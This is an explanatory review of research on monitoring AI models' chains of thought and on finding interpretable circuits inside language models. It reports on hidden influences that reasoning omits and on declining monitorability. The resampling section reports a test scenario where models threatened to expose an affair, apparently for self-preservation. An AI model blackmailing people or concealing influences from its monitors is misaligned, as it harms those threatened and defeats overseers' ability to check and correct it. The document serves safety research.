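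In one study, a model called DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. The researchers suppressed a pattern in the network's activity that went along with writing about a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The difference is borderline statistically significant, but it suggests that the stated reasoning had some connection to what produced the answer.

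Three language models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering "correct". In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters (which mark the end of a string) would make a program write past the end of its memory. This error cannot happen, because every function involved stops at the same null character. The graders accepted the claim, while a human expert with the same information rejected it.

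The other study planted a supposed expert's endorsement of a wrong answer, as in the hint tests. A monitor correctly identified whether the answer had changed in all 22 test cases. But seven attempts to find where in the network the endorsement took effect failed, so nobody knows whether the reasoning text reflects how the endorsement affected the answers. Li and colleagues point out that a rule using only the final answer would have done equally well. The study therefore shows that monitoring can succeed when faithfulness is unknown, but it does not show that the reasoning text helped.

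### Scoring what a monitor can detect

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) scores monitors directly. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the three kinds of question those monitors may have to answer: what influenced an answer, which steps the model took (such as which theorem it used), and whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task.

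The score is the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) multiplied by its specificity (the share of other cases it does not flag). A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0.

For influences, sensitivity is hard to measure because a model that gives a hinted answer might have given it anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore estimate the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused:

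R = (rate with the hint − rate without it) / rate with the hint

Suppose a hint raises the share of responses that choose B from 20% to 80%. Then R is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 60% of the responses that chose B, its sensitivity is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. With a specificity of 0.90, the score is 0.72.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses these tests, uses one set of responses to select the questions on which a hint works and another to score the monitor. Using the same set for both could distort the estimates by favouring questions on which the hint's effect looked large by chance.

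Bürger and colleagues leave out specificity because a hint can also influence responses that choose an answer other than B, which usually makes those responses unreliable examples of no influence. They use sensitivity to challenge the idea that a model's reasoning becomes monitorable once the model has to write it down. On a hard medical diagnosis task, they looked only at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the models almost never mentioned it as an influence.

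They use a patient's age as an example of how this can happen. A model may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, yet take age into account in a single step that it never writes down. The text is then necessary for the diagnosis but not for the influence of age, which is what the monitor is looking for. METR's complex clues were different because using the clue itself required writing.

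### Legibility and coverage

Tests with planted influences need many runs of the model. Emmons and colleagues proposed a cheaper check, in which a language model reads a chain of thought and gives it two scores from 0 to 4. One is legibility. The other is *coverage*, which is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the output is in the text. Emmons and colleagues illustrate the scores with a question about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, which the model correctly answers with 5:

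| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full derivation from the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| The same derivation in German, for an English question | 0 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, but no mention of the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| Full derivation, then a switch to an invented "law of triangles" that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last row gets full marks because the reasoning needed for the answer 5 is there, even though the model then rejects it. Coverage does not measure whether the text agrees with the answer, and neither score measures faithfulness. Length lowers neither score unless padding makes the text hard to follow or the important steps hard to find. Emmons and colleagues score only difficult tasks that the model solved, so the results do not cover easy tasks, where the model may not need its chain of thought, or reasoning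 that ends in a mistake.

The five models Emmons and colleagues tested averaged 97% to 99.9% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% to 99.4% for coverage. The lapses included missing calculations in DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought and steps that Qwen3 235B seemed to have guessed without admitting it. These scores are reassuring about unreadable or missing reasoning, which they were designed to detect, but less so about hidden influences. A diagnosis argued in full from laboratory values would presumably get a 4 for coverage, even if the patient's sex had been the deciding factor.

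### Whether longer texts are easier to monitor

Coverage conflicts with sparsity, because a text that includes every step is longer. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Meek and colleagues (2025) include length more directly in their measure. Li and colleagues note that this measure combines faithfulness with *verbosity*, meaning whether the text lists every factor the task requires.

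Developers have a strong reason to shorten chains of thought, since every word takes computing time. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models to write less in three ways: with a hard limit on length, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same problem. They assessed monitorability with Guan and colleagues' score, and faithfulness with Mayne and colleagues' normalised gain, which measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar cases.

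Shortening the chains of thought reduced monitorability only slightly in most cases. When the model had information about a user's opinions and adjusted its advice to suit them, the monitorability score fell by at most 0.08, even though some chains of thought were 70% shorter. A model can mention that kind of influence in one sentence. When medical questions included a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favour option A, the scores of most models with shortened chains of thought again fell little. But with the smallest length target, the score for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

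That drop followed how much shorter the texts were than the same model's originals, rather than how many words were left. Under the smallest target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer texts than a version of Qwen3-8B with a hard limit, but it scored 0.49 and the Qwen3-8B version scored 0.83. Some heavily compressed models stopped mentioning the remark. Others still mentioned it but presented it as agreeing with their own clinical argument, so the monitor had no basis for treating it as the cause.

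Faithfulness fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training, mostly because the models' answers became less consistent. The original Olmo3-7B decided whether a patient had diabetes almost entirely by glucose level, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a medium length target, its reasoning still named glucose, but its answers followed glucose less reliably. It answered yes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose, and the gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. However, one method shortened Qwen3-8B's texts by 65% while raising the average gain from 29.8% to 33.1%.

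Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained for informative reasoning directly. For each prompt they sampled several chains of thought with their outputs, then rewarded each chain of thought by

log [ probability of its output given this text / average probability of that output given each of the sampled texts ]

divided by the output's length. If any of the texts would have led to the same output, the reward is zero. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own text and 0.4 on average, the logarithm is log 2. A second term penalises changes in which outputs follow a given text, which makes it costly for the model to give its words new private meanings.

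They tested the method on three sets of harmful requests. A monitor read part of a chain of thought and predicted whether the answer would be safe. The table shows the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe answers, for which guessing gives 50%, along with the average length of the full texts in tokens (words or word fragments):

| Requests | No extra training | Trained to be informative | Rewarded for length |
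|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% (482 tokens) | 74.6% (429) | 58.6% (499) |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% (487) | 73.4% (461) | 64.7% (500) |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% (484) | 69.8% (476) | 61.4% (500) |

The informative texts were shorter and easier to monitor, partly because they less often began with a plan to comply with a harmful request when the model's answer did not comply. Such plans mislead a monitor that sees only part of the text.

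The comparison with the length reward is weaker than it looks, because the researchers capped reasoning at 500 tokens, which left that reward room to add fewer than 20. A coding experiment gives better evidence. Anwar and colleagues tried to repair a model whose reasoning had become less informative after training against a monitor. Their method raised the share of cheating solutions that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while the texts grew from 53 to 237 tokens. With a length reward that produced texts of about the same size, the monitor caught only 3.9%.

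Longer reasoning did help when the chain of thought had been compressed. Anwar and colleagues shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, which lowered its combined legibility and coverage score on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. Their method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but simply rewarding length was competitive with it. So extra words help when necessary steps are missing, but help much less when the model has stopped writing about what it is doing.

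### One chain of thought is one sample

Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different reasoning and a different answer. A reader cannot judge sampling stability from a single chain of thought.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. It said yes 46% of the time on average across eight prompts, but this figure is not typical because they chose prompts on which the answers varied. Still, a candidate rejected in one run might read a coherent argument that they were overqualified and never learn that another run would probably have had about an even chance of inviting them.

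Resampling can show which parts of the reasoning matter. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured the importance of a sentence in roughly this way:

1. Cut the chain of thought just before the sentence.
2. Have the model continue from there many times, for example 100.
3. Take the continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning, and compare their answers with those the model gives when the original sentence stays.

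A model often repeats a point a few sentences later, which makes the comparison underestimate that point's importance. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the point no longer appears anywhere in the text. They define the point's *resilience* as the number of attempts this takes, and then measure how much the answers have changed.

They applied this to a test scenario in which four models threatened to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. Some of the reasoning contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing such a sentence took one to four attempts and made almost no difference to how often the models resorted to blackmail, although a reader would naturally take it for the motive. Sentences in which the models planned the threat had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation probably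 did not drive the behaviour. The evidence more directly shows that the models did not need to write about survival to make the threat, and an inclination they never wrote down could still have played a part.

A hint that a model never mentions can influence its chain of thought gradually, without any single sentence revealing it. Macar and colleagues took reasoning written under the influence of a professor's hint, copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Models given the hint also wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often, a difference that shows up only across many chains of thought. Bürger and colleagues likewise make claims only about collections of chains of thought, since their experiments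 cannot establish whether an attribute influenced any particular response.

Anwar and colleagues used resampling to measure the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that shifts the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. The share was 24% for GPT-OSS-20B answering moral questions with a cue that favoured one option. After their training, the share was 32%, but with about 100 chains of thought, the difference could be due to chance. The average chain of thought also grew from 35 to 78 sentences, and such passages became rarer per sentence, so a reader would have more to search through.

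Resampling every sentence takes too much compute for routine monitoring. Rerunning the whole prompt a few times takes far less and is enough to show whether the answer itself varies.

### Whether other models reach the same answer

A chain of thought can also be consistent in the sense that it leads different models to the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave one model's reasoning to other models after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On a set of medical calculations, the share of cases in which two models agreed rose from 25% to as much as 66%.

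Much of this was agreement on wrong answers. The models' average accuracy never exceeded 40% with any kind of shared reasoning, so at least 26 of the 66 percentage points must have come from pairs that made the same mistake. Reasoning from a weak model could also lower a model's accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the calculations right with its own reasoning and 26% with OpenThinker-7B's. Multi-listener training also rewards agreement on wrong answers, which helps explain why it needed a separate stage for correct answers.

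Pal and colleagues then asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate reasoning from four sources for clarity and ease of following. Sources that produced more agreement among models got higher ratings, and agreement predicted the ratings better than accuracy did. Four sources are too few to establish a general pattern, and many participants lacked the expertise to check the calculations. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that agreement between models partly measures plausibility. It is also a reason for caution about using language models as monitors, because the features that make reasoning easy for another model to follow can lead that model to the same mistake.

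### What developers could disclose

Monitorability appears to be declining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Shorter reasoning does not seem to fully explain the decline, because the card describes lower monitorability "across most output token lengths" (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue, partly because better base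 models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers disclose five things about their most advanced models:

- *Access and architecture:* give qualified outsiders the raw chains of thought, along with enough detail about the model's design to check whether it still needs them for complex reasoning.
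- *Naturalness:* report the average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, using a language model whose ratings have been checked against people's.
- *Faithfulness:* report results from several kinds of test, since no single test catches every way a text can misrepresent the computation.
- *Detection:* report the share of harmful behaviours that the monitoring system misses.
- *Uplift:* report how much better monitors do with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

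None of the five directly measures coverage or how much a model's answers vary between runs. Low coverage might still show up as missed detections, but inconsistent answers could easily go unnoticed.

Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reported some of these indicators, but none had reported all five. Each indicator had been reported by at least one of the three, so reporting all five looks feasible, but the companies are hard to compare because their tests differ. Davies and Bearman hope that publishing the figures would make it embarrassing for a company to let monitorability decline. They concede that embarrassment may not be enough, because OpenAI reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway.

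## Small circuits and the behaviour they leave out

If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, anyone who wants to follow it has to look inside the network. One way is to find a circuit. A circuit with fewer parts is easier to follow but may leave out more of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

A language model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. They usually measure performance by the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", and find a circuit roughly like this:

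1. For each connection in the network, replace the signal it carries with the signal from a different prompt, such as one with other names, and record how much the score difference changes.
2. Rank the connections by this effect and keep the top ones, say 5%.
3. Ablate all the others at once and measure the score difference again.

Step 1 needs a separate run for every connection, so most methods use gradients to estimate all the effects together. To score the result, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, use

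share recovered = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3.2, the circuit recovers 80% of the gap between the two models. If the fully ablated model scored 1.0 instead, the same circuit would recover 2.2/3.0, or 73%.

Real circuits of this size can do much worse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) kept 5% of the connections in GPT-2, an early language model, for several versions of the Mary and John task. With one common gradient method, the circuits recovered between −85% and 40% of the model's behaviour on the version of the task used to find them. A negative figure means the circuit pushes the model towards the wrong name.

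### Backup heads and heads that cancel

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out by hand how the smallest version of GPT-2 does the task. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. The circuit's average score difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

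To check that they had not missed a name mover, they ablated all of them at once. The score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues therefore judged circuits by three criteria. F is the average score difference, M the full model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without a set of components K:

- *Faithfulness:* |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
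- *Completeness:* |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K within the circuit, so the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
- *Minimality:* for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score noticeably.

Suppose a model has two identical routes to the right answer, and either is enough for a score of 4.0. A circuit with only the first route recovers 100% of the model's score. Removing that route from both drops the circuit's score to 0 but leaves the model's at 4.0, so the circuit is badly incomplete. Adding the second route fixes this but doubles the circuit's size. Removing a single component from the larger circuit doesn't change its score, which is why the minimality test allows other components to be removed first.

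Wang and colleagues' circuit, which includes eight backup name movers, passed the completeness test for random sets of heads and for whole groups of heads. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full score of 3.56. They could not interpret most of these sets.

The circuit also includes heads that work against the right answer, and leaving such heads out can make a poor circuit look good. Suppose a model's helpful connections add 5.0 to its score and its harmful ones subtract 1.0, for a total of 4.0. A circuit with all the helpful connections and none of the harmful ones recovers 125% of that score. A circuit with only four fifths of the helpful effect and none of the harmful effect recovers exactly 100%, although it leaves out connections of both kinds. Something similar may have happened when Wang and colleagues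 tried a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but it failed the easier completeness tests.

Backup heads also distort the ranking the search relies on. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance fell when they replaced the signals of each group of heads. The drop was 0.14 for the main name movers and 0.74 for their backups, so a search that kept the highest-ranked heads would have chosen the backups. When the researchers also held various later components at their original values, which stops those components from compensating, the drops were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

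Adding backups makes a circuit more complete but also larger. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) started from a circuit without backups and added the eight heads that its method ranked highest. This reduced the circuit's incompleteness score, on the paper's own scale, from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit.

Some circuits have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits it had found for telling living from non-living things in four models, then repeated the search on what was left. The best new circuits recovered almost nothing. There could still be a backup spread over many connections, but it would be hard to describe briefly.

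### Why the score depends on the method of ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit with reasonable variations on the original test. The original test replaced each ablated head's output with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the share recovered substantially, in one version to well over 100%. Using the signal from one other prompt instead of an average lowered it, as did ablating at every word position. Miller and colleagues note that some versions gave scores below 0%, and that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in the circuit had they seen them.

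A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether results are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 on one prompt and 1.0 on another, and the circuit scores 3.2 and 1.5. Averaging the scores first gives 2.35/2.5, or 94%. Calculating the percentages first gives 80% and 150%, which average 115%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by calculating the percentages first. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

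The disagreement arises partly because each kind of ablation tests a different task. Wang and colleagues average over prompts that all call for a name as the next word, so an ablated head's output still carries the information that a name comes next. Setting the output to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also include the parts that make the model produce a name rather than another kind of word.

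Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit can depend on the kind of ablation, using a tiny model compiled from a known program. The model calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's signal with the one from another input changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the connection out. But setting the signal to zero removes the positions, so the circuit has to include it. Earlier researchers had concluded that three search methods failed to recover the correct circuit, but they had defined the circuit using one kind of ablation and searched for it using the other. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both and searched by connection, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

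A percentage reported without its ablation method is therefore hard to interpret, much as the most faithful attribution depends on which changes to the input someone cares about. Some ablation methods are still better than others. Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the circuit's definition, so a circuit defined by its connections should be tested by ablating connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies instead keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, which can inflate the score.

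### Size against faithfulness on a common benchmark

MIB fixes the prompts and the method of ablation, so that its scores are comparable. It tests each search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. If f(k) is the share recovered by a circuit with a fraction k of the connections, one of its two measures is

circuit-model distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that circuits of every size match the full model. Mueller and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, include:

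| Task | Random circuits | Best components | Best connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| School science questions, easy | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| School science questions, hard | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The last two columns use the same kind of gradient estimate. Choosing whole components does worse because each one includes all its outgoing connections, which quickly uses up the size limit. Results are also worse on science questions than on the simple tasks researchers have studied most.

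Circuits small enough to read have little effect on the distance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that it gives the step from 1% to 2% of connections the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking has already recovered the behaviour. A method could get a distance of about 0.01 even if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained 1% of the connections. They therefore propose a logarithmic scale, which gives much more weight to small circuits. They also measure how much removing a circuit hurts performance on its task, and subtract the harm to other tasks, since a circuit made of parts that every task needs explains little about any one task.

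MIB's second measure is the area under f(k), which is 1 if circuits of every size match the full model. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues' *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition based on MIB. The best entry for GPT-2 scored 2.43 on indirect object identification, so its circuits far outscored the full model, yet its distance was only 0.03. The two results must come from different circuits, because an area of 2.43 implies a distance of at least 1.43. Circuits that score highest on the second measure contain the parts that help and omit the parts that hurt. They are useful for finding out what supports a behaviour, but they give a distorted account of how the model behaves.

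Even among circuits of equal size, the one with the higher faithfulness score may not be the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared how well circuits from the same search method performed on new examples. In one setting, in pairs where the higher-scoring circuit did worse, it trailed the other by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A small circuit made of attention heads can still be hard to understand, because each head may do several things. Many researchers therefore build circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate the model's internal activity as a sum of a few learned features. Using fewer active features makes the sum easier to read but less accurate.

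Suppose the activity at one point is 3u + 2v + w, where u, v and w are perpendicular directions of length 1. Its squared length is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. An autoencoder that can use all three features reproduces it exactly. If it can use only two, it loses w, and the squared error is 1, or 7% of the total. If it can use only one, it also loses v, and the error is 5, or 36%. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique of these methods, observes that without pressure for sparsity the autoencoder could reproduce its input almost perfectly, but only by learning to copy it, which explains nothing. It adds that even with fixed sparsity and no error, the features are not unique.

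Penalising total feature strength to encourage sparsity can also change what a feature means. Suppose the model represents "Paris" as the sum of a "city" direction and a "Paris" direction, both of length 1 and perpendicular. With a separate feature for each direction, both features are active at strength 1, so the penalty is 2. A single feature pointing along the sum reproduces the same activity at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the "city" feature does not activate on Paris, an effect researchers call feature absorption. The "city" feature may still activate on London and Rome, so someone who labels it "cities" will be wrong about Paris even though the reconstruction is perfect.

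A circuit built from these features can include an error term for the part they fail to reproduce, which is w in the example with two features. The error term makes the totals match the real network, but nobody knows what it represents, so any path through it is unexplained. A high score that depends on error terms is a poor measure of how much of the behaviour the named features explain.

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. They work on large commercial models, but Gao and colleagues note that they do not fully explain why attention heads attend to particular words. The connections that hold across all prompts are also noisy, so researchers must analyse each prompt separately. An earlier method that built circuits from autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

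It is also unclear how much the learned features help. Mueller and colleagues tested ways to find the part of a model's activity that stores its answer to an easy science question. They transplanted the selected part from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. At the best layer of Gemma-2, selecting autoencoder features worked 89% of the time, while selecting from the untransformed activity worked 99% of the time.

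Destroying much of a model's structure may change its output only slightly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that a given change in the output probably reflects much more destroyed structure in a large model than in a small one. Destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-4 might leave enough to predict most common words correctly. If so, the same reconstruction score is weaker evidence that an explanation captures a model's structure when the model is larger.

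### Training the network itself to be sparse

Gao and colleagues avoid the second network by making the model's own weights sparse, as in the model with the quotation-mark circuit. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted text equally well. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they found the smallest circuit in each model that could perform the task to a given standard. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

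Another circuit shows how an explanation this small can be tested. The circuit, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges, decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is better evidence of faithfulness than a high score on the prompts used to find the circuit.

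Even this circuit leaves a lot out. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Most are irrelevant to this task but may matter for others.

When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

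The researchers also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A sparse model might help explain an ordinary one, although this evidence is preliminary and covers only two tasks.

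### Whether single neurons are already understandable

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed too confusing to study. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view rests largely on misread evidence.

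Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures of jobs can be explained by how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

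Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

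If neurons are this readable, circuits could be built from them directly. This would avoid the reconstruction error that an autoencoder introduces, and developers would not have to train a special model at hundreds of times the usual cost. The circuits need not be larger either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as autoencoder features.

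An explanation made of readable parts can still be long. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from the specialised blocks of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error and counted how many neurons 23 models needed for each word or word fragment. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

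Nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if every part has a clear label. That count covers everything the model needs to predict the next piece of text, but a circuit for one behaviour may need far fewer parts. Backups would still be a problem, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

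The labels also need testing. Tigges and colleagues gave their written descriptions to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate the neuron's strong activity word by word. Putting the simulated activity back into the model undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

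Incomplete explanations can still be useful. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of particular incidents.

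## Whether the same circuit is found twice

A faithfulness score applies to one circuit, found using one sample of prompts and one set of search settings. If another sample or another reasonable setting produces a different circuit with the same score, the first circuit depends on the search as well as the model. These comparisons all use the same trained model.

### How researchers measure overlap

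The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that both contain divided by the number that at least one contains. Two circuits that each have 100 connections and share 60 of them have 140 different connections in total, so their index is 60/140, or about 0.43.

The index depends on the circuits' sizes in two ways. Larger circuits overlap more by chance. In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections by the usual count, two random circuits that each contain 5% of the connections would have an index of about 0.03, while two that each contain half would have an index of 0.33. Also, two circuits of different sizes can't have an index of 1, even if one contains the other. A circuit of 16 connections inside a circuit of 28 has an index of 0.57. The index also counts every connection equally, so swapping a trivial connection lowers it as much as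 swapping a vital one.

### Resampled prompts, paraphrases and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit search as a way to estimate each connection's average effect over all prompts of some kind from a sample of them. In GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect, even when they calculated every effect exactly. With the faster gradient estimates that most searches use, it often exceeded the mean.

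Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the search then keeps only connections whose average effect exceeds a cut-off, so a small difference in the average can determine whether a connection is included. Suppose a connection's effect has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts. The average over 100 prompts then has a standard error of 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.09, the connection is included in about 84% of samples of 100 prompts, and with a cut-off of 0.10, in half of them.

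Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were the one with Mary and John, choosing a verb form that agrees with a noun, and completing a range of years with a later year. They changed the prompts in three ways and averaged the results over models and tasks:

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Circuit's answer differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
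| Resampling the same prompts, with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did, which is odd. One possible reason is that the circuits from resampling were much worse, as the last column shows. On the Mary and John task, they gave a different answer from Llama-3.2-1B on 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for the circuits from paraphrases. A search that cannot find a good circuit may return a different poor one each time, so the table doesn't show that wording matters less than sampling.

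The index also varied widely across models and tasks. Under resampling, it was 0.33 for one Llama model on the year task and 1.00 for GPT-2 on verbs. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task passed. Larger samples should make circuits more stable. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studies image models, the overlap between repeated searches rose consistently as the number of images increased from 8 to 128.

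Changing the settings can produce equally faithful circuits with little in common. On the year task, one setting produced a circuit of 28 connections in a Llama model, and the circuit's output differed from the full model's on 19% of prompts. Another setting produced a circuit of 10 connections whose output differed on 20%. The two circuits shared only 3 connections. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a similar result for whole attention heads. One search method found a circuit for the Mary and John task that was as faithful as those found by other methods but contained none of the heads that Wang and colleagues documented.

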